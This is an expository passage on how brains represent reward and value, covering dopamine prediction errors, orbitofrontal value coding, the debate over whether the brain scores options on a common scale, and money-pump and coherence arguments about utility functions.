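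This evidence mostly concerns rewards that were larger than expected. When a gamble gave the smaller reward, the drop in firing did not significantly follow the lost utility across the population, although it did in 14 single neurons. This may be because dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest, so their firing has about five times more room to rise than to fall. Another possible explanation in the paper is that the curve doesn't measure losses correctly, because animals treat an outcome below their expectation differently from a smaller gain.

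The dopamine response can also differ between two servings of the same size. In *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, monkeys bid for juice under rules that gave them no reason to bid more or less than the juice was worth to them. Their bids for the same amount varied from trial to trial, and the dopamine responses varied with the bids, so the responses did not depend on volume alone. A computer program could also predict the bids from the responses.

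Stauffer and colleagues mostly used 50% chances because people and animals distort that probability very little. People tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. If someone treats a 10% chance as if it were 20%, and a drink has a utility of 1, then a 10% chance of the drink is worth 0.2 to them rather than 0.1. In general, a chance p of a reward x, with nothing otherwise, is worth w(p) × u(x), where w is the weighting function and the utility of nothing is 0.

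Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2026), in *Full dopamine coding of basic economic subjective value*, tested both parts of this product in monkeys. They found that the dopamine signal across the population of neurons combined utility and weighted probability in a way that closely matched each animal's own choices. This match strengthens the case that the signal follows what the animal prefers. But because the weighting made a crucial contribution, the signal isn't an expected utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, which uses unweighted probabilities.

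It also raises a problem for the simple learning rule. An animal that gets the drink on one trial in ten and averages its experiences should learn a value of 0.1, not 0.2. The weighting must therefore come from something else, perhaps from how the brain interprets a cue that indicates a probability, or from unequal learning after good and bad surprises.

### The circuit that subtracts

To compute the error, the brain has to subtract the value of one moment from the value of the next. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, searched in mice for the neurons that do this subtraction. They suspected a loop between dopamine neurons and D1 neurons, which are cells in the striatum that carry one type of dopamine receptor.

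Natural rewards cause learning all over the brain, so the researchers replaced the reward with light. They altered the dopamine neurons of five mice so that light from an implanted fibre made them release dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, which is part of the striatum. They adjusted the light to cause about as much dopamine release as a drop of water does. The mice smelled one odour that preceded the light on 75% of trials and another that never did.

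Over days of training, dopamine release began to rise at the first odour and dip when the light failed to come, while its response to the light shrank. The rise and the dip were only about 5% of the response to unexpected water. In other mice with the same training, D1 neurons responded increasingly to that odour but did not respond to the dopamine. An estimate of value should behave this way, since it is a prediction of the reward rather than a signal that the reward has arrived.

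The next experiment used mice with no such training. The researchers used light to activate the D1 neurons directly, in seven patterns, and measured how the dopamine neurons responded. If D1 activity represents value, a period of stimulation is like raising the value from 0 to, say, 10, holding it there, and then returning it to 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the formula gives an error of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 at the start, 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 at each step while the value stays at 10, and 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 at the end.

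The dopamine neurons followed this pattern. They fired a burst when the stimulation started, settled slightly below their usual rate while it continued, and fired still less when it stopped. Stronger stimulation lowered the settled rate further. A circuit that measured only the change in value would have returned to its usual rate during this middle period, because the formula gives 0 for a constant value if the discount factor is 1. When the stimulation built up gradually and stopped suddenly, firing rose only a little and then dropped sharply at the end, as the formula predicts.

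The burst at the start was unexpected, because D1 neurons inhibit the cells they connect to. Campbell and colleagues think the D1 neurons probably silence other inhibitory cells, which frees the dopamine neurons to fire. They think inhibition then arrives slightly later by another route. Adding the quick positive effect to the delayed negative one gives the present value minus the recent value. They have not yet identified all the cells involved.

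On this account, the balance between the two effects sets the discount factor, since a stronger negative effect makes the animal more impatient. Campbell and colleagues estimated the factor at 0.53 per second. At that rate, a reward delayed by another 14 seconds would keep about 0.01% of its value, while rewards in the monkey delay experiment kept about 25%. The species and tasks differ, but a single factor is unlikely to govern an animal's choices. The paper suggests that many neurons with different factors could together produce hyperbolic discounting. The impatient neurons would account for the steep early fall in value, and the patient ones for the value that remains after a long delay.

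The researchers also tested the circuit with real water, by injecting a drug that silences neurons in the nucleus accumbens. If the estimate of value comes partly from this region, the drug should make the error smaller at the odour that predicts water and larger at the water itself. They found both changes, while the responses to unexpected water and to new odours stayed the same.

The result is provisional. Uchida Lab, the Harvard laboratory that did the work, still listed the paper as a preprint on its *Publications* page in July 2026. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026), an article in The Transmitter, quotes other neuroscientists on the result's importance and limits. Nathaniel Daw of Princeton thinks it strengthens the prediction-error account. Kauê Costa of the University of Alabama at Birmingham would like to see the stimulation change the animals'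 choices, because the experiment measured only facial movements. He also notes that the mice were awake, so other brain regions could have taken part.

### Learning causes instead of forecasts

In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022), Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued that the dopamine signal only resembles a prediction error. In their model, an animal that receives a reward looks back for what might have caused it. Suppose a bell rings 100 times a day and juice comes 10 times, always just after a bell. Juice follows only 10% of the bells, but a bell precedes 100% of the juice deliveries. The animal compares this 100% with how often bells occur in general, and if the difference is large, it treats the bell as a possible cause. It can then use how often a bell precedes juice to work out how often juice follows a bell.

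The two theories often predict the same firing, because a cue that causes a reward usually also forecasts it. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, looked for a case where the theories differ. They taught mice that an odour predicted a reward and then gave extra rewards between trials. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less at the odour and their dopamine response to it fell. Licking and the dopamine response to the first odour did not change when a second odour preceded the extra rewards.

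The prediction-error account explains the fall because free rewards make the time between trials more valuable, so the odour is less of an improvement. If the value of waiting rises from 0 to 3 in the earlier example, the error at the cue falls from 8.1 to 5.1. To explain why announced rewards have no such effect, the account must also give the learner a suitable way of representing the time between trials. Qian and colleagues found that a model of this kind fit their results and that the causal model did not.

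This counts against one version of the causal model in one type of task. According to Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed the model, the circuit result doesn't settle the matter either. He told Mesa that his model also involves a difference between the present state and the previous one.

### Errors about things other than value

A prediction error in value is a single number, and it is zero when a surprise leaves the value unchanged. In 2017, Yuji Takahashi and colleagues gave rats flavoured milk and sometimes switched the flavour to another that the rats liked equally well. If both flavours are worth 10, the error is 10 − 10 = 0. Some dopamine neurons still responded to the switch.

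Kahnt and Schoenbaum (2025), in *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information beyond value*, review such studies in rats and humans. They conclude that bursts of dopamine carry information beyond value. The rats in the salt experiment could have used errors in predicting what comes next, not just how good it is, to learn that the lever led to salt.

### Many forecasts at once

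The standard learning rule keeps only an average. A guaranteed 5 drops of juice and an even chance of 0 or 10 drops both get a value of 5, if each drop counts equally. Will Dabney and colleagues proposed in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020) that dopamine neurons preserve more information because they respond unequally to good and bad surprises.

Suppose an estimate V moves three times as far after a good surprise as after a bad one of the same size. With the even chance of 0 or 10 drops, it stops drifting when 3 × (10 − V) = V, so V = 7.5. An estimate with the opposite bias settles at 2.5, and an unbiased one at 5. If the juice is always 5 drops, all three settle at 5, so the spread between the estimates shows how uncertain the reward is. When the reward is uncertain, getting 6 drops is a bad surprise relative to the estimate of 7.5 and a good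 one relative to the estimate of 2.5. Dabney and colleagues found this kind of variation in recordings from mice, where different dopamine neurons switched from a drop in firing to a burst at different amounts.

Differences in patience can preserve information about time in a similar way. A neuron with a discount factor of 0.5 per second assigns a value of 5 to both 10 drops in one second and 20 drops in two seconds. A neuron with a factor of 0.9 assigns them values of 9 and 16.2, so the two neurons together can distinguish rewards that the first alone can't. Margarida Sousa and colleagues found differences of both kinds in mice that smelled odours predicting various amounts and delays. Neuroscience News' *Dopamine Neurons Map Future Rewards, Not Just Past Ones* reports that they could read the likely size and timing of the reward from 450 milliseconds of the neurons' response to an odour.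 The decoded times also correlated with when the mice began to anticipate the reward in their behaviour. Researchers at Geneva, Harvard and McGill likewise found that the brain's reward centre encodes when a reward should come, according to Neuroscience News' *Brain’s Reward Center Tracks Not Just What, But When Rewards Arrive*.

The striatum also appears to encode the spread of possible rewards. *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* reports that in mice, D1 neurons mainly encode the high end of the range, while D2 neurons, which carry a different dopamine receptor, mainly encode the low end. Destroying the dopamine inputs disorganised the information about the spread but not the information about the average. This fits poorly with the simple account, in which dopamine's role is to drive learning of the average.

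An animal that stores the full range of possible reward amounts and delays could adjust when its needs change, giving more weight to quick rewards when it is hungry and to large ones when it can wait. Simulated foragers in Sousa's study benefited from doing this. An animal that stores only an average utility can't, because it can't recover the amounts that went into the average and score them again. Storing the possible rewards would still require a separate scoring rule, because a list of rewards doesn't include how much the animal should value each one.

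### Errors and preferences

Prediction errors alone can't be used to rank outcomes, because they also depend on what the animal expected. A monkey that expects nothing and gets 2 drops of juice has an error of 2, while a monkey that expects 10 drops and gets 10 has an error of 0. Ranking these outcomes by the size of the dopamine burst would wrongly imply that monkeys prefer 2 drops to 10. Stauffer and colleagues could use bursts to compare amounts of juice because the monkeys in that test expected almost nothing at any given moment.

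An error signal also doesn't show what kind of agent it trains. An actor trained with a critic, for example, no longer needs the signal to choose. The brain may be different. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* that bursts of dopamine also directly drive an animal's response to a cue. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* describes the signal as a measure of subjective value, but acknowledges that how it affects behaviour in general is still an open question.

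The reward paradox, the question of where rewards come from, also remains unsolved. In the Harvard experiment, light inside the brain replaced water, and the circuit learned to predict the light even though it met no need. Stauffer and colleagues showed that dopamine responses follow utility, but they note that their data can't establish that dopamine neurons are its original source. Daw told Mesa that it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value in the first place.

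## Whether the brain scores options on one scale

Dopamine responses follow the utility of juice, but an animal also has to choose between very different things, such as food, safety and rest. According to the common-currency hypothesis, the brain gives each option an economic value on a single scale and then compares the values. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, adds that the scale has to represent how much more one option is worth than another. A ranking that only puts food above rest is therefore not a currency, and neither is a set of rules that link each situation directly to an action.

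One argument that the brain uses a common scale is that the alternatives look unwieldy. An animal that stored a separate exchange rate for every pair of goods would need 4,950 rates for 100 goods, and if one food stopped being nourishing, it would have to change 99 of them. With a common scale, it would need 100 values and have to change one. This shows that a common scale would be useful, but not that brains have one.

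Brain imaging gives more direct support. Sripada reviews studies in which activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with the expected value of the goods people saw. These regions responded to food, money, attractive faces and moral outcomes, and their activity predicted how people would trade some of these goods for others.

Much of the work on single neurons concerns the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, above the eyes. Padoa-Schioppa and Conen (2017), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex*, proposed that a circuit in this region makes decisions between goods. Padoa-Schioppa went further in *New insight into how brain neurons influence choices* (2020), a press release from Washington University in St. Louis, saying that people probably use the same circuit to choose a career or a spouse, and that it is responsible "every time a choice is based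 on subjective preferences".

### Monkeys choosing between juices

In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported that neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value. In their task, a monkey chooses between two juices, A and B, in amounts that change from trial to trial. It prefers A, so it takes one drop of A over one drop of B, but it will take B if there is enough of it. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, used a version in which the two offers appear one after the other. Leaving out a term for the order of the offers, they fit the choices with this equation:

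P(choose B) = Φ( a₀ + a₁ log(q_B / q_A) )

Here q_A and q_B are the amounts of the two juices, and Φ again turns a number into a probability. The monkey is indifferent when q_B / q_A equals exp(−a₀/a₁), which is the relative value of A. If a₀ is −2.2 and a₁ is 2, the relative value is exp(1.1), so one drop of A is worth about three drops of B.

The number a₁ measures how consistent the choices are. With these figures, the monkey chooses four drops of B over one of A about 72% of the time, and two drops of B over one of A about 21% of the time. Halving both a₀ and a₁ changes these percentages to 61% and 34%. One drop of A is still worth three drops of B, but the monkey more often takes the offer that is worth less to it.

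Once researchers know the relative value, they can express every offer in drops of B and look for neurons whose firing follows these numbers. They found three groups. Offer value cells respond to the value of one of the juices on offer, chosen value cells to the value of whatever the monkey takes, and chosen juice cells to which juice it takes. If A is worth three times as much as B, the groups would encode the following:

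| Offer | Value of A | Value of B | Chosen value | Chosen juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 drop of A or 2 of B | 3 | 2 | 3 | A |
| 1 drop of A or 4 of B | 3 | 4 | 4 | B |
| 2 drops of A or 4 of B | 6 | 4 | 6 | A |

The chosen value cells most resemble a common currency, because a single cell responds to both juices on one scale. A decision would need to start from the offer values, and its result is the chosen juice, so Padoa-Schioppa and his colleagues suspect that the comparison takes place in this region too. But *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites studies that found similar value signals in many brain regions, and a signal that accompanies a choice need not help cause it.

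### Adding current

In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) tested for a causal role in choice by passing electric current through the orbitofrontal cortex while monkeys looked at the offers. Their prediction relied on the fact that offer value cells adjust their firing to the range of values on offer in a session.

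Suppose that in one session the value of A varies from 0 to 12 and the value of B from 0 to 6, and that the cells for each juice fire from 0 to 10 times a second across that juice's range. One extra spike per second then represents an extra 1.2 in the value of A but only 0.6 in the value of B. If two drops of A and six drops of B are each worth 6, a current that adds one spike per second to both groups of cells will raise those values to 7.2 and 6.6. The monkey should lean towards A, the juice with the wider range.

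The monkeys' choices shifted this way, and the effect grew as the researchers raised the current to 50 microamperes (millionths of an ampere). At about 125 microamperes the shift disappeared, and the monkeys instead chose less consistently when the current was on during the second offer, but not during the first. A monkey can compare the offers only after seeing both, so the current might have disrupted the comparison. But a current that strong can also affect nerve fibres passing nearby, and through them other brain regions.

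In the 2022 study, Ballesta and colleagues reduced the current to between 5 and 15 microamperes. They ran 91 sessions with two monkeys, stimulating during the first offer in 49 and during the second in 42. The relative value of the juices stayed about the same in both cases. Choices became less consistent only when they stimulated during the second offer. The monkeys didn't make more errors or respond more slowly, and they weren't simply repeating their last choice or favouring one side.

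These results are hard to reconcile with a theory by Benjamin Hayden and Rubén Moreno-Bote, in which a choice between two options is a series of decisions to accept or reject one of them. On that theory, current during the first offer should also have affected the choice. Oddly, though, choices became less consistent at the weakest and strongest currents but not at 25 or 50 microamperes. Ballesta and colleagues speculate that weak current mainly activates inhibitory neurons, which have a lower threshold, and so upsets the balance between excitation and inhibition.

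Together the two studies are good evidence that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex influences choices between juices. They don't rule out a role for other regions, as Ballesta and colleagues acknowledge. The monkeys also chose only between drinks, never between juice and something like safety.

### Silencing the region

If the brain compares values in the orbitofrontal cortex, an animal should choose badly without it. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues tested this in rats. They silenced the outer part of the region in *Lateral orbitofrontal inactivation dissociates devaluation-sensitive behavior and economic choice* (2017) and the inner part in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018).

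The rats worked for food pellets in six varieties, including banana, bacon and chocolate. Two touchscreens each displayed a symbol. Its shape indicated the variety, and its number of segments indicated the number of pellets. A rat had to keep its nose in a port for a second while the symbols were displayed, and could then touch the one it wanted. In the 2018 study, six rats carried a protein that silences neurons under green light. On half the trials, a laser lit the inner orbitofrontal cortex from the start until the rat touched a screen.

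The laser had no detectable effect on the rats' choices. With or without it, they were indifferent, on average, between one pellet of the variety they preferred and 1.65 of the other. The experiment could have detected a change of about a tenth. The rats' choices were also as consistent as before.

Gardner and colleagues then checked whether the exchange rates were consistent with one another. If one banana pellet is worth 2 bacon pellets and one bacon pellet is worth 1.5 grain pellets, a rat with a single scale should treat one banana pellet as worth 3 grain pellets. The rats' exchange rates were roughly consistent in this way whether the laser was on or off. The rats may therefore have had a common scale, but they didn't need the inner orbitofrontal cortex to use it.

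The silencing itself seems to have worked, because in another task, where each pellet required more lever presses than the last, the rats gave up sooner when the laser was on, although they were just as willing to eat free pellets. Silencing the outer part had also left choices between pellets intact, even though it abolished the usual change in behaviour after a food loses its value. Gardner and colleagues concluded that neither part is necessary for every economic choice, and that several circuits probably support such choices in parallel.

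Experiments in mice gave a different result. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues had mice choose between juices and silenced the lateral orbital area. The relative value of the juices then varied erratically and the choices became less consistent. According to Ballesta and colleagues, the mice fell back on habits such as repeating their previous choice. But the mice identified the juices by smell, and *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* acknowledges that the silencing may have affected parts of the brain that process odours.

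The rats may have managed because they knew the pellets so well. In *Real-Time Value Integration during Economic Choice Is Regulated by Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2019) changed the value of a food by letting rats eat their fill of it. Normally the rats' choices changed at once, but silencing the orbitofrontal cortex disrupted this change. Gardner and colleagues later found that rats need the outer part of the region to learn about the goods or to revise what they have learned, but not to make choices they have already mastered.

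An experiment with monkeys supports the same conclusion. *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection* tested whether monkeys would switch to a different treat after eating a large amount of one. Silencing area 13, a part of the orbitofrontal cortex, before the monkeys ate the treat made them less likely to switch, but silencing it afterwards, just before they chose, did not.

Similarly, a trained actor in an actor-critic agent can choose without the critic but still needs it to learn. The comparison is loose, because Gardner's normal rats adjusted their choices immediately, while an actor would have needed new experience with the food.

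The stimulation and silencing results may also be compatible. Electrical stimulation adds noise to a signal that other regions may still be using, whereas silencing removes the signal, which a well-trained animal may not need. To test this, researchers could compare stimulation with silencing in the same animals on the same task, using both familiar and new goods.

### Hayden and Niv's objections

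*The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) argues that the brain may be able to compute economic values but doesn't normally use them to choose. Someone choosing between an orange and a car will take the orange if she is very thirsty and the car if she has to get somewhere, and she can do this without knowing what either is worth on a common scale.

Researchers infer the value of an option from an animal's choices, so anything that influences choices will be correlated with value. A good offer attracts attention, makes the animal respond more vigorously and helps it learn, and a neuron might respond to any of these. It might also respond to which juice is on offer, regardless of its value. Hayden and Niv cite a study by Miriam Klein-Flügge and colleagues that measured value and identity separately and found that activity in the human orbitofrontal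 cortex followed the identity of the reward.

They add that only some neurons in this region fire more as value rises. Others fire less, and most show no relationship to value. When there are few options, neurons that encode which option is present can appear to encode its value. If the order of each neuron's responses to three juices, from weakest to strongest, were random, a third of the neurons would still match the order of the juices' values or its exact reverse.

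Hayden and Niv don't cite the 2020 stimulation study, which had appeared only months earlier. The study helps answer the objection that the neurons merely identified the juices, because extra firing in such neurons wouldn't be expected to favour the juice with the wider range. But neurons that encoded how strongly the monkey preferred a juice, rather than what the juice was worth, could have produced the same bias.

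Researchers measure value through preference, so the two are hard to tell apart. Tom Schonberg and others have changed people's preferences just by directing their attention to an option, which in principle does not change the option's value. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex changed with the preferences. Defenders of value coding could reply that attention had changed the value too. Hayden and Niv think this reply makes the theory circular, because anything that affects choice would then count as changing value.

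Many responses also depend on the alternatives. In 1999 Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz found that neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. If the region supplied fixed values for the brain to compare, the response should have been the same in both cases. In later experiments that presented options one at a time, responses to the second option varied with the difference between the two. Hayden and Niv take this activity to reflect the result of a comparison, in which case it would not show what the brain had compared.

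The evidence is mixed. In 2008 Padoa-Schioppa and Assad reported more stable responses, and some of the dependence on the available options could come from cells with a limited firing rate adjusting to the range of values on offer. But that adjustment also complicates the idea of a common scale. If 5 spikes a second stands for a value of 6 in one session and 3 in another, whatever uses the signal must account for the range to compare options across sessions.

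### Choosing without values

Hayden and Niv suggest that brains often learn directly which actions to take, as an actor does in actor-critic learning. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An actor may learn to always take the third, ending up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The fourth action is as good as the third but has the same weight as the first. Nobody could recover the values from these weights, although the actor earns as much juice as possible.

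Some actors lose less information. One that keeps its choices as varied as possible, like the robot in the kitchen, would give the third and fourth actions equal weights, and its weights would reflect the gaps between all four. The numbers 0, 0, 1 and 0 are only an illustration, but they show that an agent can choose successfully without storing values.

Hayden and Niv's most striking behavioural evidence comes from an experiment that Stefano Palminteri and colleagues published in 2015. People learned which of two options was more likely to bring a reward and, separately, which of two others was less likely to bring a punishment. When they then chose between options from different pairs, they tended to prefer the better of the punishing options to the worse of the rewarding ones.

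Suppose the rewarding options are worth 0.75 and 0.25 on average, and the punishing options −0.25 and −0.75. Someone comparing values would choose 0.25 over −0.25. But someone who had learned only what to do would have a habit of avoiding the 0.25 option, because it always appeared beside a better one, and of taking the −0.25 option, because it always appeared beside a worse one.

Hayden and Niv say that learning values can't explain this result. That is true if the values lie on a fixed scale, but a person might instead score each option by how far it is above or below the average of its own pair. The rewarding pair averages 0.5 and the punishing pair −0.5, so the worse rewarding option would score 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, and the better punishing option −0.25 + 0.5 = 0.25. The person would then choose the punishing option by comparing values. The result therefore counts against a common currency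 that works across situations, but not against every kind of stored value.

Animals can also choose as a group without any member fully valuing an option. When a swarm of honeybees needs a new home, scouts inspect possible sites. About 20 features matter, including size, sunlight and safety from predators, but each scout usually checks only three or four, and not very accurately. If the site seems good, the scout returns and signals how good it was. Other bees join in, bees signaling for different sites compete for supporters, and the swarm ends up at one of the sites. No bee works out a site's total value, but an observer who measured the scouts' signals would find them weakly correlated with it.

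Hayden and Niv use the swarm to show how a correlation with value can arise in a system that never calculates value. The example is weaker evidence against a single scale, because each site has some number of supporters at any moment, and this number works like a rough score on which all the sites compete. The swarm has no separate stage at which it values the sites before comparing them.

### The additivity test

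Hayden and Niv also propose a test. If neurons encode the worth of offers, their response to a pair of symbols that each promise 0.1 ml of juice should resemble their response to a different symbol that promises 0.2 ml. The pair must be new to the animal, so that it can't have learned the pair as a separate item. The response also shouldn't change if researchers alter the animal's preference without changing the worth of the juice, such as by showing the animal one symbol more often.

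As of 2021, they knew of no one who had run this test. The closest study may be a 2019 paper by Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz, *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves of Revealed Preference Theory*. An indifference curve joins all the combinations that a chooser likes equally, such as a lot of one juice with a little of another and the reverse. Signals that follow such a curve are the same for every combination on it. This is strong evidence that neurons combine the two components, but it does not by itself show that they respond correctly to combinations the animal has never seen.

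Adding juice to juice would also fail to distinguish a neuron that tracks value from one that tracks total volume. A stricter test would mix the juices. If one drop of A is worth three drops of B, and the juices are no better or worse together than apart, a neuron that tracks value should respond to a new offer of one drop of each as it does to four drops of B. A neuron that tracks volume would respond as it does to two drops.

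### Sripada's defence

Sripada accepts many of the critics' observations but denies that they refute the common currency. He replies that actors use value while they learn. Larger rewards change an actor's weights more, so rewards from food and from safety have to be on the same scale, even if the actor never uses that scale when it chooses.

Sripada also argues that the final weights convey information about value, because they identify the actions that bring the most reward. This part of his reply is weaker, because weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0 show which action is best but not how much better it is, and his own definition of a common currency requires magnitudes.

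The point about learning is sound, but Hayden and Niv had largely granted it. They wrote that reinforcement learning could be said to presuppose a common currency for rewards, and their argument was about the values of particular goods at the time of choice. Sripada's claim that all reinforcement-learning algorithms use a common currency is also nearly true by definition, since reward in these algorithms is a single number. The claim would hold even for a robot that learns from reward but remembers only a tendency to turn left. It is still an open question whether one such number drives all of a brain's learning.

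Another problem for the common currency is that the brain may contain several systems for choosing, with outputs in different forms. Sripada imagines a planning system that values option A at 12 and option B at 4, while a system of learned habits recommends B without assigning values, so the two outputs can't be compared directly. He suggests that the brain instead compares the systems, by estimating how good the results of following each would be and subtracting something for the time and effort involved.

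Suppose that planning finds the better option 90% of the time and takes 3 units of effort, while habit finds it 70% of the time and takes 0.5. If the better option is worth 10 and the other is worth nothing, then after subtracting effort, planning is worth 9 − 3 = 6 and habit 7 − 0.5 = 6.5, so the brain should rely on habit. If the better option is worth 20, planning is worth 15 and habit 13.5, so the brain should plan. But if planning were no more accurate than habit, it would be worth 14 − 3 = 11, and raising the stakes would give the brain no reason to plan.

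Wouter Kool, Samuel Gershman and Fiery Cushman found this pattern in people. Higher rewards made people plan more, but only in tasks where planning improved their results. A simple rule such as "plan when the stakes are high" would have made them plan more in both kinds of task. This supports Sripada's claim that people weigh the advantages and disadvantages of different ways of deciding, but it doesn't show that they compare the options on the same scale.

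He treats heuristics, or shortcuts for deciding, in the same way. With the priority heuristic, a person compares options on the most important feature, picks the winner if the difference is large enough, and otherwise goes on to the next feature. She never adds up an option's total value, but she has to choose this heuristic over others. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths proposed that people learn how well each strategy works in each kind of problem, counting the time it takes against it. In their experiments, this model did better than three simpler explanations.

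Sripada concedes that a person using a heuristic doesn't choose among the options directly by value. He also says the evidence on how people select heuristics and systems is not decisive. He answers the objection that people's preferences change with context by arguing that such changes refute utility theory's consistency axioms but don't rule out a mechanism that gathers information about value unevenly.

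His replies separate several claims that the phrase "common currency" had run together. They have different consequences if someone changes the scores after training, as an engineer might reverse the sign of a program's utility function:

| When the brain uses the scale | What it scores | Effect of changing the scores after training |
|---|---|---|
| While choosing among options | Goods or actions | Choices change at once |
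| While learning | The rewards that follow actions | Choices change only with further learning |
| While selecting a system or heuristic | Ways of deciding | Choices change only if the newly selected method picks a different option |

Only the scale in the top row has the role that Padoa-Schioppa claimed for the circuit in the orbitofrontal cortex. Sripada therefore defends a common currency by giving up the claim that people consult it whenever they choose, and he agrees that this simple version was rightly criticised. The broader version is more plausible but harder to test, because a choice that ignores the value of the options can still fit it if that value affected the person's earlier learning or her choice of heuristic. Sripada answers that experiments could refute each proposed mechanism, and that the view would be false if all or most of them were refuted. But the mechanisms are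 separate, and evidence for one is weak evidence about the others.

### Goods without a common measure

Even at the level of learning or choosing a strategy, Sripada assumes that different kinds of goods can share a scale. Walasek and Brown (2023) reject this assumption in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*. They argue that people compare options only with respect to a particular value that matters at the time, called a covering value, and that no higher scale connects the covering values.

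Their main example is a university hiring a professor. One candidate has an h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite her) of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a rating of 7. The committee can easily say who is the better researcher and who is the better teacher, but according to Walasek and Brown, it can't say whether a 22-point lead in h-index outweighs a 3-point lead in teaching, because no common value of "academic quality" underlies both.

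This view still allows trades within a single covering value. If being outgoing and being conscientious both make someone a better teacher, a lot of one can make up for a lack of the other. The difficulty arises only when more than one covering value matters. A chooser can then pick one covering value and ignore the rest, or count how many each option wins on. A ranking of the options on each covering value is enough for either method, because neither depends on how much one option beats another.

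Rankings have a cost, however, which Walasek and Brown illustrate with three apartments, where 1 is the best rank:

| | Rank on location | Rank on rent | Rank on size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Apartment 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Apartment 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose someone compares apartments two at a time and prefers the one that is better on more features. Apartment 1 beats apartment 2 on location and size, apartment 2 beats apartment 3 on location and rent, and apartment 3 beats apartment 1 on rent and size. These preferences form a cycle, which couldn't happen if each apartment had a single score. Voting can produce the same kind of cycle, with voters in place of features. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more options can always give a consistent result while meeting a few reasonable conditions. Walasek and Brown apply the theorem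 to one person's choice and conclude that some inconsistency is unavoidable if people have only rankings to work with.

This is one explanation of why people are inconsistent, but inconsistent choices can also come from noisy use of a common scale. The theorem applies only if people have nothing better than rankings, but most apartment hunters know the rent in dollars and can say roughly how much more they would pay for another room. Walasek and Brown doubt that such answers reflect a stable scale. They cite a study in which the amount people would pay to avoid pain depended strongly on how much money they had available.

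They also find the brain evidence unconvincing, because a neuron could signal how well an option satisfies one covering value without measuring all options on a single scale. This is a fair objection to the juice experiments, since a thirsty monkey could compare all the juices by how good they taste. It applies less well to the imaging studies in which brain activity predicted how people traded off money against seeing attractive faces.

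To explain results of that kind, Walasek and Brown argue that brain activity can correlate with utility even if the person never computed it. Someone who chooses by whichever feature varies most among the options will often make the same choices as someone who maximises utility. Defenders of the common currency object that one can compare the variation of two features only if they are in the same units, so this way of choosing fails for unlike goods, where a common currency would be most useful. Walasek and Brown reply only that this argument exposes the conflict economists face when they look for their model of choice in the brain.

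The psychologist Jonathan Baron describes a case in which people seem to trade different kinds of goods easily. A pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection can take a drug that raises her risk of miscarriage by one in 100,000. Nearly anyone would take it without hesitation, which suggests to Baron that people can weigh the two dangers against each other. Walasek and Brown answer that a simple rule, such as dealing with the more serious danger first, would lead to the same choice.

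Changing the numbers would help distinguish the two explanations. Someone who weighs the dangers on one scale should accept a steadily larger risk of miscarriage as the infection becomes more dangerous, whereas someone who follows a rule with a fixed cut-off should keep the same limit however dangerous the infection is. A steady rise would still not show that she had a universal scale, because she might be able to weigh these two dangers against each other but not know how to weigh one of them against her career. Showing that she had a universal scale would also require her trade-offs between different pairs of goods to be consistent with each other, as the rats' exchange rates for pellets were.

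## How far the choices of animals and people fit a utility function

A brain without a common scale could still make the choices that a utility function predicts. Some theorists expect any capable agent to make such choices, whatever goes on inside it. They argue that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will sometimes give up things it values and get nothing in return, and that it will then either lose out to more consistent agents or learn to be consistent itself.

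### Money pumps and what they prove

The usual illustration is the money pump. Suppose a shopper prefers a cherry tart to an apple tart, a banana tart to a cherry tart, and an apple tart to a banana tart, and will pay 10 cents for each improvement. If she starts with an apple tart and $3, she will swap it for cherry, then banana, then apple again, and have $2.70 left. After 30 swaps she has an apple tart and no money.

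She can avoid the money pump by looking ahead. Suppose she knows that the trader will make these three offers in order and will leave as soon as she refuses one. If she accepted the second offer, she would also accept the third, since she prefers apple to banana, and would end up with the apple tart. She likes the cherry tart better, so she pays 10 cents for it in the first trade and refuses the second. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz designed a money pump that works even on agents who reason this way. But how much an inconsistent agent loses depends on the offers it gets and on how it plans.

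A cycle also violates only transitivity, and a utility function requires the other axioms too. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley argued that, contrary to a common claim, no theorem proves that an agent must maximise expected utility or else follow a strategy that is worse, by its own standards, than another it could have followed. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent that satisfies their axioms has a utility function, but their proof does not cover what happens to agents that violate them. Showing that such an agent loses something requires a separate argument for each axiom, with its own assumptions about how the agent chooses.

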